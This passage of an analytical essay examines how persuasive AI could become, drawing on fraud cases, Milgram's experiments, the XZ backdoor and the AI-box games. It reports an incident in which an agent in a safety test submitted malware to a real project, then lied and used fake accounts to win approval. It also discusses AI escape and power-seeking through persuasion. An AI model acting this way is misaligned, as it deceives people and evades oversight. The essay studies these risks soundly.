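Randomised evidence about warnings on bank transfers is much scarcer, and people's responses to browser warnings are only a rough guide to how they will respond when a trusted friend has asked for the money. AARP, an American organisation for older people, had researchers at Virginia Tech evaluate its programme for training bank staff to intervene. Trained employees reported saving customers about 16 times as much money as untrained employees did, but self-reports may be inaccurate, and a few large cases could account for much of the difference.

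A delay can help even if the customer ignores the warning. Since October 2024, UK law has allowed payment firms to hold a transfer for up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. During that time the customer may talk to someone or see evidence that contradicts what they were told. Without randomised trials of such delays, we don't know how many customers change their minds while they wait.

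A warning that comes after the target has paid can still stop a persuader from keeping the money. IBTimes UK's *FBI Recovered $679 Million From Scammers Last Year* reports that in 2025 the FBI froze $679 million of about $1.2 billion in fraudulent transfers eligible for its recovery process. It advises victims to report within 48 hours, before the money has passed through several accounts. The process is mainly for bank transfers and generally can't recover cryptocurrency or gift cards. No one can take back a secret that the target has revealed, although a company can change a stolen password.

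Requiring a second person's approval makes the persuader's task harder from the start. The persuader who needed any one of ten clerks, each with a 20% chance of giving way, succeeded about 89% of the time. That would fall to 62% if the payment needed any two of the ten, and to 4% if it needed two particular clerks, so it matters a great deal who chooses the second approver.

The two approvals also have to be independent. If the second clerk trusts the first and accepts 80% of what the first approves, the persuader's chance with two particular clerks rises from 4% to 16%. Two clerks who consult the same AI assistant aren't independent either. Obozrevatel raises a similar concern about research teams using models that share the same preferences. A second clerk who objects may make it easier for the first to refuse, as dissenting peers did in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments.

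### When the prospect of exposure deters

In the alarm model, an alarm ends an attempt already under way. The prospect of an alarm may also stop a persuader from trying. Suppose a consultant would gain £10,000 if the accountant paid a false invoice but would lose £200,000 in future earnings if exposed. With a 20% chance of success and a 5% chance of exposure, the expected gain is £2,000 and the expected loss is £10,000. The consultant has good reason not to try, even though exposure is unlikely. A fraudster using an invented name might lose only the name if exposed, and so would find the same odds attractive.

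Experimental evidence suggests that likely exposure deters people with something to lose. For *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Officials in randomly chosen villages learned before construction that the government would certainly audit their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%. The share of spending that went missing fell by about 8 percentage points. Some money still disappeared, so even a guaranteed audit didn't deter everyone.

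Whether exposure would deter an AI persuader depends on who operates it. A company that sells an assistant could lose customers and face fines if someone proved that the assistant secretly favoured certain suppliers. Since the same instructions may run in thousands of conversations, discovering them in one could expose all the others. A criminal group using a downloaded model has no customers to lose and may be beyond the reach of the courts.

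An AI system pursuing a goal of its own might lose its access to people if its operators found out. That risk can deter the system only if it takes the loss into account when choosing what to write and expects to gain more from future access than from acting now. If its goal is to get a single payment today, the threat of losing access tomorrow gives it little reason to hold back.

### Developers' thresholds and European law

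Most users can't inspect a model's instructions, so some detection has to happen before release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause severe harm. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached this level. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results the company published with that model.

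The finding that the frequency of manipulative tactics doesn't reliably predict success is a problem for monitoring live conversations. Software that counts appeals to fear could flag failed attempts and miss successful ones. It would also have missed the agent in Anthropic's trial, which used honest arguments.

In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the main risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, which had included it since December 2023. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Later in 2025, however, it signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories agree to assess four risks in their most advanced models, including harmful manipulation.

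A binding rule in the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Disclosure tells people the source of a message but not its aim, so Gallegos and colleagues' evidence suggests it may do little to make the message less persuasive.

Article 5 of the Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative uses of AI. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only to practices that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. They also look for smaller harms in their tests, partly because small harms to many individuals could add up to a large one for society.

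The ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques also concerns decisions that people would not otherwise have made. Researchers can estimate how often a technique leads to such decisions by comparing people exposed to it with a control group. Someone investigating why a particular accountant approved an invoice has no control group, and would have to work from the assistant's instructions and the conversation record.

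## Real campaigns of manipulation, by people and by AI agents

The EU's ban covers manipulation that causes significant harm, which the AI experiments could not test. Most of the evidence about such manipulation comes from cases of people manipulating other people. These cases are a biased sample, because failed attempts rarely leave a record.

### Obedience in the laboratory

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments whose results include failures as well as successes. In the procedure described in Milgram (1963), a volunteer took the role of teacher in a supposed study of learning, while an actor played the learner. The experimenter told the teacher to give the learner an electric shock for each wrong answer, moving up one level each time on a fake generator that went from 15 to 450 volts. When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter had four set replies, the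 last of which was that the teacher had no other choice. If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) compiled the results of the many versions of Milgram's obedience experiment. In the baseline version, where the learner screamed in the next room, 25 of 40 teachers went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who had read the plan expected little more than one in a thousand to do so. The often-quoted figure of 65% (26 of 40) comes from a version in which the learner didn't cry out.

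In another version, which was close to a control group, the teachers could choose the shock level themselves, and only 1 of 40 went to the maximum. The orders therefore seem to have raised the rate by about 60 percentage points, three times the larger petition effect, for a much worse act. The comparison isn't as clean as in the petition experiments, because Milgram ran the versions one after another instead of randomly assigning people to them.

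Obedience fell sharply when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone. Only 9 of 40 teachers then continued to 450 volts. Milgram reported that some teachers gave weaker shocks than ordered while assuring the experimenter that they were following instructions. In a similar version, the experimenter left recorded instructions, and 15 of 40 continued. The combined rate of 30% is probably a better guide than the baseline to what a persuader limited to messages could achieve, because such a persuader can't be in the room with the target and may not know whether the target has done what they claim.

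Dissent had an even larger effect. In one version, the participant worked alongside two other teachers, both actors, who refused to go on, and only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. The exact rates are uncertain because each version had so few people, but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Across 21 versions of Milgram's experiment with 740 participants, 43.6% of people gave the maximum shock, and a majority did so in only 8 versions. Most people remember the experiments for the baseline result. *Manufacturing Pessimism* accepts that the situation influenced participants but argues that Milgram selected and framed his findings to support a bleak view of human nature. It cites archival research suggesting that he refined the procedure beforehand to get high rates of compliance. This is a serious objection to a claim about how obedient people usually are,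 but it matters less for what a persuader can get people to do, since a persuader would also keep whatever methods worked.

A more damaging criticism is that many participants may have seen through the experiment. In *Behind the Shock Machine* (2012), Gina Perry, who also worked on *Meta-Milgram*, argued from Milgram's records that only about half of the participants fully believed the shocks were real. Of those, 66% disobeyed, so if she is right, the true rate of harmful obedience was nearer to a third.

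Ethics rules now prevent a full repeat of Milgram's experiment. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests, because 79% of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the end. According to The Psychologist, 70% of Burger's participants were willing to go beyond 150 volts, compared with 82.5% in the 1960s. If we assume that 79% of them would also have continued to the end, about 55% of all participants would have given the maximum shock. This estimate is also limited because Burger screened out people whom the experiment might distress.

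Burger didn't find that a refusing peer significantly reduced obedience, which seems to contradict Milgram's result, but he used one dissenter instead of two. His experiment also stopped at about 150 volts, the point at which the first actor refused in Milgram's version.

### Orders from a voice on the telephone

Despite Milgram's telephone result, orders given by phone can be effective. In *An Experimental Study in Nurse-Physician Relationships* (1966), Charles Hofling and colleagues had a man telephone 22 hospital nurses, say he was a doctor, and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug for a patient. Hospital rules forbade taking such an order by phone from a stranger, yet 21 nurses were on the way to giving the drug when an observer stopped them.

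Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got a very different result in *Hospital Nurses' Compliance with Medication Overdose Orders* (1977). This time the nurses knew the drug and could consult colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to give the overdose. We can't tell which change mattered more, but both gave the nurses something other than the caller's authority to rely on.

For about ten years, until 2004, a caller used the same kind of authority to get people to commit serious abuse. He phoned American restaurants, mostly fast-food chains, claiming to be a police officer. He told the manager that an employee had stolen something and directed the manager to search the employee. In *A Hoax Most Cruel* (2005), Andrew Wolfson of the Louisville *Courier-Journal* reported about 70 incidents in some 30 states.

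The last known call, in April 2004, was to a McDonald's in Mount Washington, Kentucky. An assistant manager strip-searched an 18-year-old employee on the caller's orders and later left her own fiancé to guard the employee. Over the next few hours, the caller got him to sexually assault the employee.

The caller needed only a vague description of the supposed thief to begin, and the assistant manager supplied a name. He also claimed to have her boss on another line, which made his orders seem to have the company's approval. His demands grew in steps, starting with a search that a theft might seem to justify. While she stayed on the phone with him, she wasn't talking to anyone who could tell her that the police don't work this way.

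One employee at the restaurant refused the caller's instructions, but the call continued. Later a maintenance worker also refused, which helped make the assistant manager suspicious. She phoned her boss, who had not been speaking to any police officer. This independent check exposed the caller and ended the hoax.

These calls became famous because some of them succeeded, and nobody knows how many managers hung up. The 70 incidents would mean a success rate of 10% if the caller made 700 calls, but only 1% if he made 7,000. A jury acquitted the only man prosecuted as the caller, so there is no confession that could tell us the total. The incidents prove that a caller can get some ordinary people to commit serious abuse within hours using only his voice, but we can't use them to estimate the chance that any particular manager would have obeyed.

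### American prisoners in the Korean War

Captors have far more control over a target than a caller does. During the Korean War of 1950 to 1953, Chinese forces held thousands of American prisoners, some for more than two years, and tried to win them over to communism. The captors decided what the prisoners ate and read, whom they lived with, and which letters reached them.

The psychologist Edgar Schein interviewed returning prisoners and described the programme in *The Chinese Indoctrination Program for Prisoners of War* (1956). The captors removed natural leaders by separating officers from enlisted men, and they recruited informers, which made prisoners afraid to confide in each other. Prisoners had to attend lectures and discussion groups. The captors often began with small demands, such as copying out an answer, and rewarded cooperation with food, cigarettes or privileges.

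Schein distinguished compliance, doing what the captors wanted, from conversion, coming to believe what they taught. The programme produced a good deal of compliance, with prisoners signing peace petitions, making radio broadcasts and informing on one another. A study for the US Army by Julius Segal (1956) classed about 15% of the returning soldiers as having collaborated significantly and only about 5% as active resisters. Most of the rest had gone along just enough to avoid trouble. Schein found few real converts and, given how much effort the Chinese had made, judged the programme a failure at changing beliefs.

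When the Korean War ended, 21 American prisoners refused to go home. About 4,400 others returned, so fewer than one survivor in 200 stayed. Not all of the 21 had converted to communism. Some had informed on fellow prisoners and feared punishment at home. Clarence Adams, a Black soldier from Memphis, later said he had wanted to escape racial discrimination. Most of the group eventually left China. But the number who stayed could also understate how many prisoners changed their minds, because one who had come to admire communism might still have wanted to see his family.

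An AI with only a chat window has much less power than these captors, who controlled the food and could punish people. But the programme wasn't a good test of skilled persuasion, because it consisted largely of mass lectures, often through interpreters, and the prisoners knew exactly what their captors wanted. The results show that people's actions can change much more than their beliefs. Most of the prisoners stopped complying once they were free.

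### Romance and investment fraud

Fraudsters persuade people to hand over large sums without holding them captive. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud, with reported losses of about $6.6 billion, or roughly $137,000 per complaint. A few very large losses raise that average. Reported losses from romance and confidence fraud came to another $672 million. Many victims never report the crime.

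Fraudsters often combine the two frauds. A stranger starts a friendship or romance online, talks to the target daily for weeks, and eventually mentions a profitable investment. The target deposits a small amount on a website that the fraudsters control. The website shows a profit, and the fraudsters may let the target withdraw some of it. The target then deposits larger amounts. When the target tries to withdraw everything, the fraudsters demand a tax or fee first.

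Targets make the first payment because they trust the scammer. The successful withdrawal then seems to prove that the investment is real, and it is especially convincing because targets think they have tested the investment themselves. Because they keep it secret, relatives who might question it don't get the chance. As the deposits grow, admitting the truth means accepting both a financial loss and the end of a relationship, so another payment can seem easier than stopping. This helps explain why most of the people the FBI called in Operation Level Up hadn't realised they were victims. The week-long WhatsApp study reproduced the early friendship but not the payments.

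Financial training doesn't reliably protect people from manipulation. In 2023 Shan Hanes, the chief executive of a small bank in Kansas, sent $47.1 million of the bank's money to a cryptocurrency fraud in less than six weeks. He had already put in his own savings and stolen from his church and an investment club. Bank staff made the transfers on his instructions. A neighbour whom he asked for a $12 million loan recognised the scam, but by then the money was gone. The bank failed, and a court sentenced Hanes to more than 24 years in prison. Among publicly known cases, his is about the closest to an accountant ruining themselves because of messages from a stranger.

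This still doesn't mean that fraudsters could do the same to any banker they chose. Suppose a fraudster messages 100,000 people. A thousand reply, 100 are still talking after a month, and 30 of those send money. The fraudster succeeded with 30% of the people who talked for a month but only 0.03% of those contacted. Investigators and journalists mostly hear from the 30 who paid, so they see few of the failures.

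Fraudsters may even discourage sceptical people deliberately. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that a ridiculous opening message can be profitable. A fraudster loses money by spending time on long conversations with people who will never pay, and an implausible story puts off nearly all of them at the start. Herley supported this with a mathematical model rather than fraudsters' own accounts, and his argument fits crude email scams better than carefully built romance scams.

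A persuader who needs one particular accountant's approval can't select targets this way, because they can't move on to someone else if the accountant resists. But 0.03% isn't the accountant's risk. Most of the 100,000 people received a single generic message, while a persuader with one target could study that person and try repeatedly. We can learn very little from figures on fraud losses about how often that would work.

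### Two attempts on software maintainers

Attackers who want to get malicious code into a particular piece of software have to win over the specific people who maintain it. Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on. Anyone can propose a change to this software, but only a maintainer can accept it.

Most Linux systems include XZ Utils, a set of tools for compressing files. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to its maintainer, Lasse Collin. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) shows other accounts complaining on the project's public mailing list in the spring and summer of 2022 that Collin was too slow and should hand the work to someone else. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that XZ was an unpaid hobby. The complaints continued, and Jia Tan, who was patient and did good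 work, gradually took over much of the project.

The complaining accounts had almost no other online history, and investigators suspect they belonged to the same operation. If so, the operation created the pressure with one set of identities and offered relief from it with another. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the accounts.

In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many of the affected machines. Collin never agreed to the backdoor. The attacker had persuaded him to share control, which was a reasonable thing for an exhausted volunteer to do, and after that could release it without his permission.

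Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who wasn't involved in the project, discovered the backdoor in March while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. The backdoored version had reached only test and early-release editions of the major Linux systems. If the backdoor had run a little faster, it might have spread much further before anyone found it.

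An AI agent tried something similar in July 2026 and failed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether models could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in 9 of that model's 43 runs.

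In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malware to myNetwork, a real project on the code-sharing site GitHub. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had mistakenly concluded that infecting the project would get it into the simulated network. The agent researched the developer, sent emails carrying malicious downloads, and tried to win approval in public.

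Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer. The agent rewrote the code to look harmless, claimed the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second false account said it had reviewed the code and found it safe. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that another false account thanked the second for its independent review.

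Demir didn't know that he was arguing with an AI, and he told Reuters that the two accounts' replies made him doubt his own conclusion. But he could check the code without relying on anyone's word. He ran it in an isolated environment, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer rejected the change.

The agent's behaviour was alarming because nobody had told it to deceive people, but the incident is weak evidence of how persuasive such agents are. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs replayed from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Those figures measure how often a model attempts the attack, not how often a maintainer would give in.

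The agent may also not have tried as hard as it could to seem genuine. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated versions of the test and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. That doesn't excuse the attack, because the model frequently went ahead even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

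The two campaigns differed most clearly in patience. Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work before releasing the backdoor, while the agent's attempt lasted 34.5 hours and relied on accounts with no record of contributions. Jia Tan also hid the malicious code from ordinary review, whereas the agent put its own in a public proposal. In the alarm model's terms, Jia Tan was a gentle persuader and the agent was a pushy one. Neither case shows how an agent would do if someone ran it patiently for two years.

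### Comparing the cases

| Case | Information about the target | Time | Observation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram, experimenter present | Very little | One session | Experimenter watches the teacher | 25 of 40 give the maximum shock |
| Milgram, orders by telephone | Very little | One session | Experimenter can't see the teacher | 9 of 40 |
| Milgram, two peers refuse | Very little | One session | Peers object openly | 4 of 40 |
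| Hoax police calls | A few details, some supplied by the target | Up to several hours | Caller keeps the manager on the line | About 70 known incidents, unknown number of failures |
| Korean War captors | Extensive, partly from informers | Up to about three years | Captors isolate prisoners from one another | Widespread compliance, 21 stay |
| Romance and investment fraud | Whatever the target reveals | Weeks or months | Fraudster encourages secrecy | Billions of dollars lost, unknown number of failures |
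| XZ Utils | Public messages, including about the maintainer's health | Over two years | Public, but looks like ordinary work | Attacker gains control, outsider finds the backdoor |
| Mythos 5 agent | Public research on the developer | 34.5 hours | Public, and an outsider objects | Maintainer refuses |

Success doesn't seem to have required knowing much about the target. Milgram's experimenter and the hoax caller knew almost nothing about the people they directed, but had, or claimed, an authority that those people already respected. The captors knew far more about their targets and converted hardly anyone. But converting someone is much harder than getting them to perform a single act, so this comparison isn't a fair test of how much information helps.

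The cases fit better with the claim that observation matters. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell to 10% when peers refused to go on, and independent checks ended both the Kentucky hoax and the attempt on myNetwork. But only Milgram varied observation while keeping nearly everything else the same. In the other cases, the people, the acts and the persuaders' skill all differed too.

Only the two software cases, and perhaps some of the frauds, involved a persuader who needed a particular person. One attacker succeeded with the maintainer and the other failed, which isn't enough to estimate a success rate. Even the XZ attackers may have approached people other than Collin. In April 2024 the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, said it had received suspicious emails urging it to make their senders maintainers of a popular project, although they had done little work on it.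 The foundation gave none of them access. If the same group sent those emails, it was also choosing among targets, and XZ Utils is the project where the approach happened to work.

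## Whether a far more capable AI could do much better

The agent that failed to get malware into myNetwork was impatient and made mistakes. A more capable one might be as patient as Jia Tan and never mistake a real project for a simulated one. People have long argued about how much more persuasive such a system could become, and the two sides often discuss different claims.

### Three claims that people run together

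The debater experiments support the claim that AI persuades better than human experts on average in short text conversations. Evidence for this claim does little to support the much stronger claim that an AI with enough time could get most people to do most things, including things that would harm them. Nor does it do much to support the most extreme claim, that an AI could make anyone do anything. Someone can reject the most extreme claim and still accept that an AI could get most people to do most things.

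A scale that appeared in online discussion of superpersuasion in 2026 has five levels.

| Level | What the persuader can do |
|---|---|
| Below human | Persuade people of some things, but less well than a friend or a fairly good salesperson |
| Ordinary human | Match a friend who really wants something, or the best salesperson at the local car dealership |
| Charismatic leader | Get some people to devote their lives to a cause they wouldn't have chosen |
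| Hypnotic | Go well beyond any human, by giving huge numbers of people individual attention or by getting someone to act wholly out of character |
| Arbitrary control | Trigger any action the target's body can perform |

Superpersuasion begins at the fourth level of the scale, which combines how much a persuader changes people with how many people it changes. A persuader can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A leader who gets one listener in a thousand to give up everything is extraordinarily persuasive, but would probably fail with any given person. Current AI is also hard to place on the scale. It beats elite debaters in a short text chat, but no experiment has shown it getting people to reorganise their lives around a goal it chose.

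### What exceptional persuaders show

The case for large gains starts with cult leaders and demagogues, some of whom have achieved remarkable things by persuasion. It would be a coincidence if the most persuasive person so far had reached the limit of what persuasion can do. An AI could also combine talents that no single person has all of. Each of these leaders attracts only some people, but if most people are susceptible to at least one of them, a system that could imitate them all might persuade most people.

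To do this, the AI needs enough information about the target to know whom to imitate. The petition experiments included a small test of this idea. When the model could choose among seven strategies, it did only slightly better than when it used the best single strategy. If different strategies worked on different people and the model could tell who needed which, choosing among them should have worked far better. Either the strategies mostly worked on the same people or the model chose badly, and a more capable AI could fix only the second problem.

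The debater experiments also show little sign of exceptional talent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that, after accounting for chance, persuaders in the same group differed by a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points, compared with an AI effect of nearly 14. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions did no better than those who had relied on facts. Great persuaders may be too rare to turn up among 275 people, or their power may depend on things that a short text chat with a stranger leaves out, such as a reputation, a crowd and months of contact.

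Famous persuaders also depended heavily on circumstances. Hitler was already a practised speaker in 1928, when his party won 2.6% of the vote. In July 1932, after the Depression had put millions of Germans out of work, it won 37%. Grigori Rasputin influenced Russia's last tsar and tsarina largely because they believed he could heal their haemophiliac son, and men who resented this influence murdered him.

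*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay on how an AI might gain political power, replies that such careers weren't all luck. Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opportunity, and an AI could wait too. It could also back many ambitious people at once and concentrate on whoever was making progress. This is a good reply if the AI needs only one of them to succeed, but the plan takes a long time, and throughout it nobody must notice that the same AI is behind them all. The strategy is less useful against one accountant, because the persuader can wait for the accountant to have a bad month but can't switch to someone more promising.

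### Rehearsing on simulated people

An AI could prepare more thoroughly than any human persuader. It could write a thousand versions of a message, try each on a simulation of the target, and send the one that worked best. It could also plan several exchanges ahead.

The reward model in the *Levers* experiments, which picked the most promising of several drafts, was a primitive version of this. It made open models somewhat more persuasive but barely improved commercial ones. Producing more drafts wouldn't necessarily help, because a long search with a poor predictor tends to find messages that score well but don't persuade the real person. The AI would need a better predictor, which requires access to the target or at least to many similar people.

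The data needed to train a far more persuasive AI is hard to get. A chess program can be trained on the result of every game, but a persuader often can't tell whether someone acted on its advice, or whether they would have done so anyway. Researchers also have to pay people to take part in experiments. A company that sells products through a chatbot could avoid much of this difficulty by tracking purchases across millions of conversations. Its model might become very good at selling, but it would learn much less about getting people to hand over an employer's money, because hardly anyone in the data would have done that.

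A commenter on the essay suggests that evolution has optimised humans far more for persuading one another than for mathematics, so machines may take longer to surpass us at persuasion. The tie between the slowed-down AI and the coached debaters fits this. AI's lead so far seems to come mainly from how fast it writes, and evolution didn't optimise humans for typing speed. But the tie doesn't show that either side was close to the limit of how persuasive a speaker can be.

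### How much control is possible through text

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that no intelligence, however great, could find ten words that would make him kill himself, because "words don't work that way."

He is very probably right about the ten words, and there are good reasons to doubt that arbitrary control is possible. To trigger a chosen action directly, an AI would have to know a person's brain state in great detail, predict how it would change, and produce the right state using only text or sound. Researchers can find strange inputs that make an artificial neural network misbehave because they can copy the network and test it millions of times, but nobody can do that with the accountant's brain. Even with a copy, small errors might ruin the prediction within moments, as they ruin long-range weather forecasts. Even hypnosis generally needs a suggestible person in a suitable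 setting, and hypnotists can't make people do just anything.

However, Caplan's example gives the persuader no time and no information about him. Over a longer conversation, words can lead people to do drastic things by changing what they believe is happening, and this requires no knowledge of neurons. The restaurant managers who obeyed the hoax caller did so because they thought he was a police officer.

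A persuader also doesn't need much data to choose between approaches. Suppose there are a million approaches and exactly one would work on a given target. Twenty yes-or-no answers could in principle identify it, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. An evening's chat contains much more information than that. But the persuader would have to know which questions to ask and what the answers implied, and perhaps none of the million approaches would work.

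Intelligence can't compensate for every handicap. A chess program that starts with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player. Human persuaders often offer money, a job or their company, and an AI with only a chat window can't provide most of these. It also can't easily make a refusal awkward, because a person can close the chat if the AI gets angry, while someone who angers their mother by refusing will have to face her again.

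An AI can avoid some of these handicaps by concealing that it is an AI, as the agent in the week-long WhatsApp study did, or by being useful. An assistant that has saved the accountant hours of work every week has already given them something they may be reluctant to lose. Both approaches take time, and concealment fails as soon as anyone finds out.

### When a modest advantage is enough

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that a small advantage over humans might be enough. The clearest case is a persuader that can choose among many people. Suppose that one person in a thousand would carry out some damaging act after talking with an AI. If the AI approached 5,000 people, and each decided independently, the chance that at least one would do it is more than 99%.

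That calculation assumes the AI can reach 5,000 people without anyone raising an alarm. If each refusal had a 1% chance of ending the whole attempt, the AI's chance of ever succeeding would be only about 9%. Making it ten times as persuasive would raise that chance to about 50%. An AI therefore has little need to become more persuasive unless people are watching it, in which case it would gain a lot.

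Small improvements also matter when a message is close to the point where it would keep spreading on its own. If each reader passes it on to 0.95 new readers on average, it will reach about 20 people for each person who starts it and then die out. If readers become 10% more likely to pass it on, the average rises to 1.045, and the message will keep spreading until it runs short of new readers. But rivals can improve their messages too, and this kind of spread doesn't help anyone who needs to persuade one particular person, such as a company's accountant.

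The essay suggests the heads of AI companies as targets for a persuader that focuses on one person. In its account, they would be unusually easy to win over because they are inclined to trust something they helped create, and once persuaded, they could give an AI access to their company's software and users. This is speculation. These people also have colleagues, boards and security staff, and they have heard more warnings about manipulative AI than almost anyone.

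An AI in this position might not need much persuasive skill. If it had given good advice for years and summarised most of what an executive read, the executive might follow its recommendations without needing to be persuaded, much as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. Human experts with their own agendas have always advised politicians without controlling them, but politicians can usually follow the argument or ask a rival expert. Those checks would weaken if the subject became too difficult for any human to follow, or if the rival expert consulted the same AI.

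The essay also cites people who developed delusions while using chatbots as clear evidence that existing AI can control humans. This claim is too strong, because in many of these cases the chatbot may have been encouraging a belief the user already had.

### People and institutions that adapt

The essay responded to a friend who thought society would resist. Unlike a computer with a security flaw, which stays vulnerable until someone fixes it, people become suspicious after a strange experience and tell others. Something like this happened on a small scale when quiz takers learned to distrust Claude after it argued for answers they knew were wrong. Persuasion also attracts opposition. If an AI campaign starts to win votes, its opponents have a reason to expose it or run their own.

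People can adapt only to an influence they have noticed, and adapting takes time. The hoax police calls went on for about ten years, and investment fraud still brings in billions of dollars despite frequent warnings. A persuader that needs only one irreversible act may get it before anyone has adapted. An AI can also learn from its failures, and could apply what it learned in one conversation to thousands of others. Defenders could share their discoveries just as quickly, but only if someone reported the attempts.

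Hackenburg and colleagues describe two barriers that greater skill wouldn't necessarily remove. People may come to dismiss arguments they recognise as AI-generated, although labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive so far. Platforms may also demand stronger proof of identity, which would reduce an AI's reach however good its arguments were. Such checks would do more to stop strangers than to stop an assistant the accountant already uses every day.

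### The AI-box experiments

Some people have proposed keeping a dangerous AI in a sealed computer and letting it communicate only by text with the people guarding it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since around 2000, thought a superhuman AI would persuade its guards to let it out. In 2002 he began testing the idea with people who disagreed. In these tests, which became known as the AI-box experiments, he played the AI and the other person played a gatekeeper who could release it.

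The two players typed to each other in private for at least two hours. The AI player could lie but couldn't offer real money or make real threats, and won only if the gatekeeper released the AI knowingly, not by being tricked into typing the words. The AI player also decided the result of any test within the story. If the gatekeeper demanded a cure for cancer, for example, the AI player could say that the AI had supplied one. The gatekeeper had to keep talking, but could refuse to release the AI for any reason or none.

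Yudkowsky wrote these rules after the first two games. Those games began with only the time limit and a promise of secrecy, though he says he followed the AI player's rules in both. In March 2002 he offered Nathan Russell $10 to keep him in the box, and in July he offered David McFadzean $20, but both let him out.

In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky describes three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked how he behaved when losing. His record is three wins in five games. If we treat these as a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

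Other people have played since. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, after losing an earlier game. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a gatekeeper's loss. We can't work out a success rate from reports like these, because people have less reason to write about a game in which the gatekeeper kept refusing for two hours.

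If the reports are honest, the games show that people can be wrong about what they would refuse to do. In noughts and crosses, a careful player can always avoid losing, however clever the opponent is. Gatekeepers seemed equally safe, since they could just keep saying no. The first two even stood to gain money by doing so, but they still released the AI. Caplan's confidence about what words could make him do is therefore not strong evidence, although releasing an imaginary AI is trivial compared with the act in his example.

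It is much harder to learn why the gatekeepers gave in, because the rules prohibit either player from revealing anything except the outcome without the other's consent. Yudkowsky didn't want sceptics to read the winning argument and decide that it wouldn't have worked on them. This concern is reasonable, but secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the argument would work on a real guard. A gatekeeper might, for instance, have given in because they thought a surprising result would make people take the dangers of AI more seriously, a motive that someone guarding a real AI wouldn't have.

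The gatekeepers were also an unusual group. When he wrote the rules, Yudkowsky would play only against people who advocated boxing and couldn't imagine how an AI might persuade them. People who take part in arguments about AI strategy may be unusually willing to accept an argument's conclusion, however strange. The later players struck him as curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them, and two of the three kept him in the box. They also had far more money at stake, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

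The rules gave the AI player access by forcing the gatekeeper to keep talking, and they almost eliminated observation. One gatekeeper had sole authority and couldn't consult friends. Yudkowsky suggested harder versions, including one with several gatekeepers who could report their conversations to one another. Those would be more like a well-run company, where an accountant can't approve a large payment alone.

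Prisons are a rough comparison. Prisoners have years of contact with their guards and a strong motive to persuade them, but very few talk their way out. Persuasion does sometimes help. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a prison in Dannemora, New York, after befriending an employee, Joyce Mitchell, who smuggled in tools, but they still had to cut their way out. Other staff, locked doors and regular checks make it hard for a prisoner to escape by persuading one person. A similar system might contain an AI for as long as the people running it kept to the rules.

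### Extrapolating from current experiments

Current trends don't suggest that AI will become hypnotically persuasive any time soon. In the *Levers* experiments, the persuasive effect grew by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, doubling an effect of 13 points would take about eight such increases, or a hundred million times as much computing power. Training aimed specifically at persuasion could produce larger gains with less computing power, but so far it has added only a few points.

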